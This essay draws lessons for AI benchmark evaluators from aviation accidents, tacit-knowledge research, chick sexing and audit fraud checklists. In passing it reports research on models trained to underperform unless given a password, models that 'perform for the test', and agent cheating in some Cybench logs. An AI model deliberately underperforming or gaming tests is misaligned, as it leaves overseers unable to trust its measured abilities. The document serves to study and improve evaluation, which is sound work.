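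Most deviations are harmless, which may itself be a problem because pilots seldom learn from them. On 11 flights, the plane came in to land without settling at the right speed, path or engine power. The airlines' rules required crews to abandon the landing if this continued below a certain height. Of the nine crews that reached that height with the problem uncorrected, eight continued and landed safely. After each safe landing, the crew could have concluded that the rule was unnecessary. An evaluator who skips a check on the grader and publishes a score that nobody challenges gets the same misleading feedback.

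Rank mattered too. Captains pointed out 28% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers pointed out only 12% of captains' deviations. Dismukes and Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about them.

### Looking without seeing

In 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking, answered before looking, or said that something was set correctly when it wasn't. Dismukes and Berman suspected that some of these pilots had been "looking without seeing." A pilot who has just set a switch, and has found it in the right position on hundreds of earlier flights, may look straight at it and see the position he expects. Berman could see only which way a pilot's head was turned, so he couldn't tell how often this happened.

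Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said it had happened to them. It may also have happened on Delta Flight 1141 in 1988, whose crew tried to take off without extending the flaps, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. On the cockpit recording, one pilot calls out "flaps" and another gives the correct response less than a second later, which left little time to check. Flight Safety Australia's *One thing at a time* describes a similar accident in 2008, in which the crew of Spanair Flight 5022 went through their remaining checklists without noticing that the flaps were up, and 154 people died.

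A reviewer who has found 40 correct answer keys in a row may be just as likely to overlook an error in the next one. One of the pilots Berman observed guarded against this by pointing to each switch as he called it out. A reviewer could similarly work out each answer and write it down before looking at the key.

Reliable machines can also make people less watchful. As a plane nears its assigned altitude, a pilot is supposed to call out "1,000 feet to go" before an automatic chime sounds. Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews missed this call about a third of the time, often because they waited for the chime. Wiener had described this habit to the NTSB as "primary-backup inversion," because the machine meant to back up the pilot had become the main safeguard. An evaluator who reads only the transcripts that a scanner flags is also using a backup as the main safeguard.

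### A skipped checklist

On August 16, 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after taking off from Detroit with its flaps retracted. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) found that the crew had not used the taxi checklist, whose first item was the flaps. The captain was supposed to call for the checklist and the first officer was supposed to ask about any unusual delay, but neither did. They had been busy with a change of runway and a missed turn. An automatic warning should have alerted them, but the system had no power, and the NTSB couldn't determine why.

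Until eight months earlier, the flaps had also been on the before-takeoff checklist. When the airline moved the item to the taxi checklist, it kept it on both lists during the changeover, then removed it from the before-takeoff checklist in December 1986 with the regulator's approval. The crew went through most of the before-takeoff checklist that evening, though not in the prescribed way, so a flaps item there might well have saved them.

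In 1969, after another crash without flaps, the NTSB had already recommended a reminder of all critical items immediately before takeoff. Even after investigators find the right lesson, someone has to keep it on the checklist. It would help to record the reason for each item where anyone who wants to delete it will see it. The appendix to the Agentic Benchmark Checklist already does part of this.

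A 2008 presentation by Dismukes and Berman, *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, covers 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist didn't catch it. This doesn't show how often checklists fail, because the sample leaves out flights where a checklist caught the mistake and prevented an accident.

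### The wrong engine at Kegworth

Northwest's crew would have been safe if they had followed their checklist, but the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 had a harder problem on January 8, 1989. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) describes how a fan blade broke in the left engine on the way from London to Belfast. The plane shook and the pilots smelled burning. They shut down the right engine, which was working normally. The damaged left engine lost power as they came in to land, and the plane crashed beside a motorway. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

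The crew had a checklist for shutting down an engine, but it could help only if they chose the correct engine. The captain thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, and he suspected the right-hand engine because of what he knew about the air conditioning. The first officer began to say "left," then said "right." Nineteen seconds after the shaking began, the captain told him to throttle back the right-hand engine.

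The shaking stopped almost immediately, which convinced the pilots that they had found the fault. But they had also just disengaged the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, and this probably allowed the damaged engine to settle. They had changed two things at once and credited the wrong one. An evaluator who changes the prompt and the time limit together can make the same mistake when the score improves.

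The vibration gauge kept showing a high reading for the left engine, but neither pilot remembered noticing it. The captain rarely looked at these gauges because he considered them unreliable. Older gauges had been unreliable, but the type in his plane was better. His experience had gone out of date, as an evaluator's knowledge of a particular model soon does.

The crew applied a correct procedure to a wrong diagnosis, but Trimble found that they had also acted too soon and against their training, which taught pilots to examine all the instruments and identify the problem before doing anything. That instruction is general, like reminding a doctor to think again. A rule to read out both engines' vibration levels before shutting one down would have been harder to skip.

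A checklist can guide a diagnosis if its writers know where the fault could be. The 737's checklist for smoke from the air conditioning had the crew switch off one part of the system at a time and see whether the smoke stopped. Evaluators could write a similar list for a familiar benchmark, starting with the tools and the grader, but writing one for a new kind of agent would be much harder.

### Too many procedures on Qantas 32

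On November 4, 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst soon after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments damaged the wing and cut wiring, which caused faults in many systems at once. The plane's computer displayed a long series of warnings, many with a procedure to follow. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through them.

Having correct instructions for each fault wasn't enough, because the faults could interact. Some procedures called for moving fuel between tanks, but the crew decided against it because they could not be sure that the damaged fuel system was sound. They had to ask whether each instruction still made sense for an aircraft in that condition. The crew had the help of extra pilots, five in all, and landed with all 469 people safe.

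The Qantas 32 crew followed most of the procedures. They had a specific reason to doubt particular steps, and they took time to discuss it. Their case doesn't show that crews should trust their judgment over their checklists, since the captain at Kegworth had trusted his own judgment too. An evaluator whose scanner reports a dozen faults in one benchmark may face a smaller version of the Qantas crew's problem. One broken tool might have caused most of the faults, and fixing each one separately could introduce new errors.

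### What evaluators have and what they could build

Aviation checklists depend on conditions that AI evaluation mostly lacks, the first of which is standard equipment. Airlines write each checklist for one type of aircraft, where every control has a known place and purpose. Even a small change in equipment can cause trouble. The Kegworth pilots had moved to a new version of the 737 after a one-day course, and their airline had no simulator with the new engine display. In a survey after the crash, 64% of the airline's pilots who replied thought this display did not effectively draw attention to rapid changes.

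Evaluators can't keep models from changing, but they can hold the versions of the benchmark, scaffold and environment constant and write a short checklist for that combination. A general checklist for all agent benchmarks is more like a single checklist for every type of aircraft. It can remind a team to test the grader, but it can't specify which output to expect.

Pilot licensing would be harder to copy. British Midland's pilots had simulator training every six months, including a mandatory test. Evaluators have no comparable license, although OpenAI tested the developers who screened SWE-bench. An exam needs agreed answers, and evaluators could agree on missing software or wrong answer keys more easily than on whether an agent gave up too early. Evaluators could also practice on transcripts with planted faults, but they would practice only on faults someone thought to include. Even after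 the accident, British Midland's simulators could not reproduce the combination of heavy vibration and fumes.

Investigation is the condition most worth copying, because it supplies the checklist items. After Kegworth, investigators made 31 safety recommendations. They passed such recommendations to the regulator as soon as they had decided on them, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. The Northwest crash led the NTSB to call for research on checklists, and Dismukes and Berman report that many airlines revised their lists after Degani and Wiener's study. This took years, and crews still took off without flaps, but airlines could learn from one another's crashes.

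Evaluators already have good material for investigations. A transcript shows an agent's actions in more detail than the flight recorder showed the pilots' actions at Kegworth, and anyone with the same model and environment can repeat the attempt. But no one requires evaluators to investigate errors and publish the findings. OpenAI, for instance, didn't publish its verdicts on individual SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so other teams couldn't learn as much from the faults. Developers, or the governments that rely on their scores, could require a public report whenever someone withdraws or substantially corrects an important result. The report would state the cause of the error, how long it went unnoticed, and which check should have caught it.

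Such a rule would still miss errors that nobody notices. Aviation's best way to find them is the one Dismukes and Berman used, observing ordinary flights without waiting for an accident. An outside reviewer could similarly choose published evaluations at random and examine the transcripts, the grader and the team's completed checklist. The reviewer would need the developer's cooperation, as Berman needed the airlines'. The reviewer would also have to record small lapses without punishing people for them, because punishment would give teams a reason to hide them.

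## Can a skill that experts struggle to explain be written down or taught?

Written guidance for evaluators often leaves the hardest step unexplained. METR's guidelines, for example, include a warning about scores that vary too much between attempts but no threshold for how much is too much. An experienced evaluator may recognize it by looking but be unable to explain how. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which people use reliably but can't fully state. If recognizing spurious results depends on it, a longer checklist won't help much, though people might still learn the skill through practice.

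### The case that some skill resists rules

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was that people can recognize a face without being able to describe the features they rely on. Knowing the rule behind a skill may not help someone learn it either. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he explained that a cyclist stays upright by steering into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and nobody learns to ride by memorizing it.

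The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, applied a similar idea to expertise in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Novices follow the same rules regardless of the situation, such as changing gear at a fixed speed. Experts have seen so many situations that they recognize what to do without consciously applying a rule. The brothers predicted that programs built from the rules experts give in interviews would perform worse than the experts.

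In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using published instructions alone. Every successful team had been in contact with someone who had a working laser. One important detail was the length of an electrical lead, which some builders got right by copying a working model without knowing that the length mattered.

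The laser example also weakens the argument, because once someone discovers that the length of the lead matters, anyone can write it down in one line. Experts may be unable to explain a skill because no explanation would be enough, or because nobody has found the right one yet, and an observer cannot easily tell which. The Dreyfus brothers' prediction was about programs that follow human-written rules. Language models learn largely from examples, so they might acquire a skill that nobody can put into rules.

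### The experimenters' regress

Collins found a harder problem in the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that his detectors had picked them up. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Their results counted against Weber only if their detectors worked. But a working detector is one that gives the correct result, and nobody knew whether the correct result was to find waves.

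Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017), he thought that calibration alone couldn't break the circle and that scientists had to reach an agreement essentially external to the experiments.

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, replied that Weber's critics had good experimental reasons for rejecting his claim. They had calibrated their detectors by adding pulses of known energy and checking whether their analysis found them. Their method found these pulses more reliably than Weber's did. Several groups with their own detectors also failed to find waves. Weber had also reported matching signals in his own data and another group's, although the two recordings were made four hours apart. By 1975, as Nautilus recounts, physicists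 had agreed that his claim was unsubstantiated.

Collins answered that calibration works only if the planted pulses are similar enough to real waves, and that Weber could have held out longer by denying that they were. Weber argued that real signals might have a different shape, but his critics also analyzed their data with his preferred method and still found nothing. Franklin has the better argument in this case, because Weber would have needed a separate excuse for each piece of evidence. Collins is still right that someone has to judge how closely a planted signal must resemble a real one.

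Later physicists planted signals to test themselves as well as their instruments. In September 2010, a few members of the team behind LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory in the United States, secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues analyzed it for months and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was fake. LIGO did not detect a real signal until 2015.

### A test whose right answer is unknown

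AI evaluators can face the same circular problem. Suppose a new model passes 20% of difficult tasks. That is a fair measure of its ability only if the scaffold suits the model. But to know whether the scaffold suits it, the evaluator needs to know whether the model could have done better, which is what the test was supposed to measure. METR was in roughly this position in 2024, when it couldn't put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do.

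Franklin's three remedies all have equivalents in AI evaluation. An evaluator can calibrate a test by submitting reference solutions and running an older model whose score is well established. These checks can confirm that the grader and environment work, but not that the scaffold suits the new model. On CORE-Bench, for instance, the CORE-Agent scaffold suited Claude Opus 4.1 but gave Opus 4.5 a score far below its ability.

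A model with a known hidden ability is the equivalent of a planted signal. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tested whether someone without the password could recover the ability. A little further training on good examples often recovered it fully. Weber's objection applies here too, because a real model might underperform for reasons that training affects differently.

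Independent methods include using a second scaffold, another benchmark or a different team. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. For example, if a model refuses dangerous-looking tasks in both scaffolds, the two low scores will match but provide little evidence about its ability.

The regress isn't a serious problem for most faults, because an evaluator can find and fix them without knowing the model's true ability. It matters most for the claim that a model can't do something, because a better scaffold might always exist. Physicists who find no gravitational waves use planted signals to report how strong a wave they would have noticed. Evaluators could similarly report how much hidden ability their methods had recovered from models like Greenblatt's, which would give readers some idea of how much the evaluators might have missed.

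### How novices learned to sex chicks

Professional chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex for egg producers, are often mentioned in discussions of tacit knowledge. They look for a pinhead-sized structure, called the bead, inside the chick's rear opening. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts say they often have no idea how they decide.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, put much of the skill into words. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and had him circle the important area in 18 photographs. They noticed that the bead in these areas was usually rounded in males and pointed or flat in females. They put this on a single sheet that took about a minute to read, with sketches and directions for finding the bead.

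They then tested 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing. Each novice judged the 18 photographs twice, in a different order each time and without learning which answers were right. Only one group read the sheet between the tests. Five professionals judged the same photographs once.

| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
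| Novices who received no instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The instructed novices also made mistakes on mostly the same photographs as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each photograph rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after it. This suggests that the novices had learned something close to what the professionals used, at least for photographs.

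The result doesn't show that a minute of reading can replace years of practice. The photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had seen pictures of the bead before. With a live chick, they can change the pressure of their fingers and watch how the bead moves. After Biederman and Shiffrar adjusted for how common each type is, the professionals scored 84.1% and the instructed novices 89.8%. But the professionals reported more than 99% accuracy at work, where their pay depended on careful records of it. The novices also never had to handle a bird, and they knew that exactly half the photographs showed males.

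The last few percentage points of accuracy matter a great deal in chick sexing. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they lost money if they were right less than about 97% of the time. A novice who was right 89.8% of the time on live birds would have lost almost $27 per thousand chicks, while a professional at 99.4% would have earned nearly $8. The professionals said they took about two and a half months to reach 95% but an average of 3.3 years to reach their best, largely because they had to learn the rare types.

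So a short rule covered the common cases, and the rest took long experience. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of rare types could shorten that learning too. How they found the rule may be as useful to AI evaluators as the result. Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to work out the difference from the same photographs, and succeeded only after an expert showed him where to look. Researchers could similarly ask experienced evaluators to mark the line in a transcript that first made them suspicious, then look for what the marked lines have in common. The evaluators wouldn't need to explain their skill.

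This might work less well for transcripts than for chicks. One visible contrast is enough to determine the sex of most chicks, and cutting the bird open settles any doubt. A spurious failure can have many causes, and the sign of one may be a mismatch between two passages thousands of lines apart, or something missing from the transcript.

### Fraud checklists in auditing

Financial auditors have a job more like an evaluator's. They check company accounts that are usually honest and have to notice when something is wrong, even though a dishonest manager will try to hide it. Many audit firms give their staff a checklist of "red flags" for fraud, such as a weak board of directors or unusually high debt.

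In an experiment by Karen Pincus (1989), some auditors used a red-flag questionnaire and others didn't. The questionnaire made no significant difference to their risk ratings when the company was honest. When the company had committed fraud, auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those without it, so the questionnaire made the two companies harder to tell apart.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, had 69 auditors assess a company from a real enforcement case. Again, those who used a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those who didn't. Auditors given a standard program of audit procedures also planned less effective investigations than those who had to design their own. Because the company was fraudulent, the experiment doesn't show whether auditors without a checklist would have been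 too suspicious of honest companies.

In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood gave 140 auditors with an average of about three years' experience a description of an invented textbook publisher. Some descriptions included irrelevant facts, which lowered the auditors' estimates of the risk of fraud. The effect was greater among auditors using a list of red flags. Wood's explanation is that the list encourages auditors to compare the client with a typical fraudulent company, so anything that doesn't match seems reassuring, even a meaningless detail like which paid holidays the company gives. In earlier research that Wood cites, irrelevant facts also swayed moderately experienced auditors but not partners and experienced managers.

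A benchmark checklist could mislead in a similar way if a long run of satisfied items reassures a reviewer about the one serious fault.

*On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* (Boritz and Timoshenko, 2014) argues that these experiments don't discredit checklists in general. Some of the criticism concerns generic lists used by individual auditors, who have to weigh the answers in their heads. The paper recommends tailoring the list to the client and combining the answers with a formula. Some evidence supports using a formula. One statistical model, based on a few factors including weak internal controls, rapid growth and managers who lied to the auditors or evaded questions, assessed 77 fraud cases significantly more accurately than practicing auditors did. It was about as accurate as the auditors on companies without fraud. But building such a model requires a good record of past frauds,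 and its weights could go out of date.

Working in groups may also help. *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) found that groups with a list of risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on the list less. Tina Carpenter (2007) found that teams of auditors who brainstormed had fewer ideas than the same people working alone, but more good ones. The Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing best practices* advises teams to share ideas freely before sorting them into categories, since too much structure too early can stop people from thinking of new ones.

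Breaking the judgment into smaller questions has had mixed results. Michael Favere-Marchesi (2013) found that audit managers who assessed fraud risk in parts were more sensitive to some warning signs. But Chad Simon and colleagues (2018) found that auditors who rated the likelihood and size of a risk separately worried less about high-risk schemes than those who made one overall judgment. Rubrics for transcripts often break a judgment into separate conditions too, so they are worth testing against a reader's overall verdict.

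The most encouraging results come from teaching auditors how warning signs fit together. Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues (2022), in *Fraud Risk Assessment*, summarize two of their experiments in which a one-page story of a real fraud worked better than a traditional checklist. The stories helped novices organize their knowledge more as experts do and improved experienced auditors' assessments. One of the large accounting firms that took part changed its training as a result.

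*Designing Decision Aids to Promote the Development of Expertise* (2012) reports a similar effect in two experiments with accounting students. Some used software that arranged fraud information the way experts do, and their judgments became more like experts' than those of students using other software, even when nobody had told them to learn from it. Judging like an expert is only useful if the experts are right, which the comparison assumes.

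The auditing studies are better evidence against generic lists of warning signs than against writing expertise down. Unlike such a list, a written fraud story shows which signs appeared together, which facts were irrelevant and how the case turned out. An account of how Princeton's team and Nicholas Carlini traced the faults in CORE-Bench could do the same for a new evaluator.

### Hardt's case for a science of benchmarks

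Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, thinks general principles can replace much of the craft of benchmarking. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) introduces his new book on the subject and reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. He makes the argument at greater length in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems).

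Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but thinks their success needs explaining. Researchers published their test sets and competed on them for years, which was bad practice according to statistical theory, and the field still made real progress. His explanation is that a benchmark's ranking of models is much more reliable than its scores. Models that did better on ImageNet, a famous set of labeled photographs, generally did better on other image collections too, although their scores changed. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era models from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection, the models ranked in the same order.

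This result holds less well for language models. They train on huge and largely unknown parts of the internet, so a worse model may rank higher because it saw more material like the test. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) objects that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Hardt agrees this is a problem and suggests training every model on the same material for the task before testing it. Many outside evaluators can't do this because developers of the leading models don't give them the weights.

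Hardt also points out that combining many tasks into one ranking is like combining votes, and no method avoids every problem. Suppose an evaluator ranks models by their average position on three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, and model B does the reverse, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. The evaluator then adds two weaker models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average position worsens to 2, so B takes the lead, even though neither model's answers have changed.

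Reliable judges become harder to find when models are as good as the people or software grading them. Researchers can use a small number of correct human labels to remove some of a model judge's bias. But Hardt reports that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

Evaluators can write down and teach these principles, and the voting problem would be hard to discover by reading transcripts. The principles are less helpful for finding the cause of one strange score, such as a tool that silently drops the end of a file. Hardt's strongest evidence also concerns rankings, and a benchmark could rank ten models perfectly while underestimating them all. A decision about whether a model is safe to release often depends on its absolute ability.

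Gasser, Mayer-Schonberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI oversight should instead rely on inquiry because benchmarks miss how models "perform for the test." Inquiry would probably catch some faults that fixed tests miss, but it would depend even more on the skill of the people doing it.

### Practice with planted faults

Trainees could learn that skill by diagnosing transcripts with known faults. A teacher could cut off a tool's output, put an error in an answer key or remove a required format from the instructions, then run an agent and check that the change affected the result. Trainees would write down whether the result was spurious, what caused it and which lines supported their view. They would see the answer immediately, which evaluators seldom do in real work, and could rerun the task to test their explanation.

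The set should also include sound transcripts, because a course can easily make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. In an invented example, a trainee reads 40 transcripts before the course and another 40 after it. Each set has 10 faulty transcripts and 30 sound ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty transcripts flagged | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Sound transcripts flagged | 3 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
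| Share of flags that are right | 63% | 40% |

After the course, the trainee finds more faults but raises four times as many false alarms. Psychologists measure how well someone tells two categories apart with a number called d′. They convert the share of faulty cases flagged and the share of sound cases flagged to positions on a normal curve, then subtract the second from the first. The trainee's d′ falls from about 1.3 to 1.1. With so few transcripts, that fall could be due to chance, but the results don't show that the trainee has become better at recognizing faults.

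Practice sets also contain far more faults than real work does, which can lead trainees to expect too many. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A trainee who does well when a quarter of the transcripts are faulty may therefore miss more faults when cheating affects 0.3% of them, as it did in CAISI's Cybench logs. Airport security services deal with this by occasionally adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. An evaluation team could add faulty transcripts to its ordinary reviews, as long as someone removed them before calculating the score.

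Planted faults may also be too obvious or too similar to those in the lessons, so the final test should include real faults that later reruns confirmed. These should come from benchmarks the trainees haven't seen and include at least one kind of fault the course never mentioned. Whoever grades the trainees' explanations shouldn't know who has taken the course.

Real cases are already available. The faults in τ-Bench Airline and CORE-Bench have published explanations, and in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu asks readers to find the problem in flawed benchmarks. In one exercise, a list of computer speeds gives 20 nanoseconds for reading from a random place in memory. Luu's friend Jamie immediately found this odd because he expected about 100. The test program took each location from a list prepared in advance, so the processor could probably start one read before finishing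 the last. If so, 20 nanoseconds is the average time per read when several overlap, and a single read takes longer.

Jamie's reaction depended on knowing roughly what the number should be, though it might look like intuition. Evaluators could practice this by writing down an expected score and range before each test, then checking how often the result falls within the range. A library of cases would be most useful if it recorded what first looked wrong, which explanations the evaluator rejected and what settled the question. Similar lessons have helped a language model judge SWE-bench tests, mainly in Python.

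### Courses for evaluators

Organizations have begun to offer courses in AI evaluation. *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026) describes a five-month program that accepted 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Epoch AI and other groups gave sessions, and the fellows presented their own research in Valencia. Mason-Williams found that the program helped with judging whether a test measures what it is meant to. This is encouraging, but it is one participant's impression.

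Monoid AI Safety Hub's *Announcement* describes a free course, taught in Russian, that was due to run from March to June 2026 for 100 to 150 people. Participants would use Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software, and keep a journal explaining their choices. This should help instructors see how participants reason as well as whether their code works. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, sells a $3,000 bootcamp in AI testing that gives participants priority access to a certification exam.

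None of these descriptions covers whether participants got better at finding faults. The program in Valencia would be a good place to find out, because it had far more applicants than places. The organizers could choose at random among equally qualified applicants, then test everyone, admitted or not, on the same transcripts at the end. Any difference larger than chance would then probably be due to the course rather than to the kind of people it attracts.
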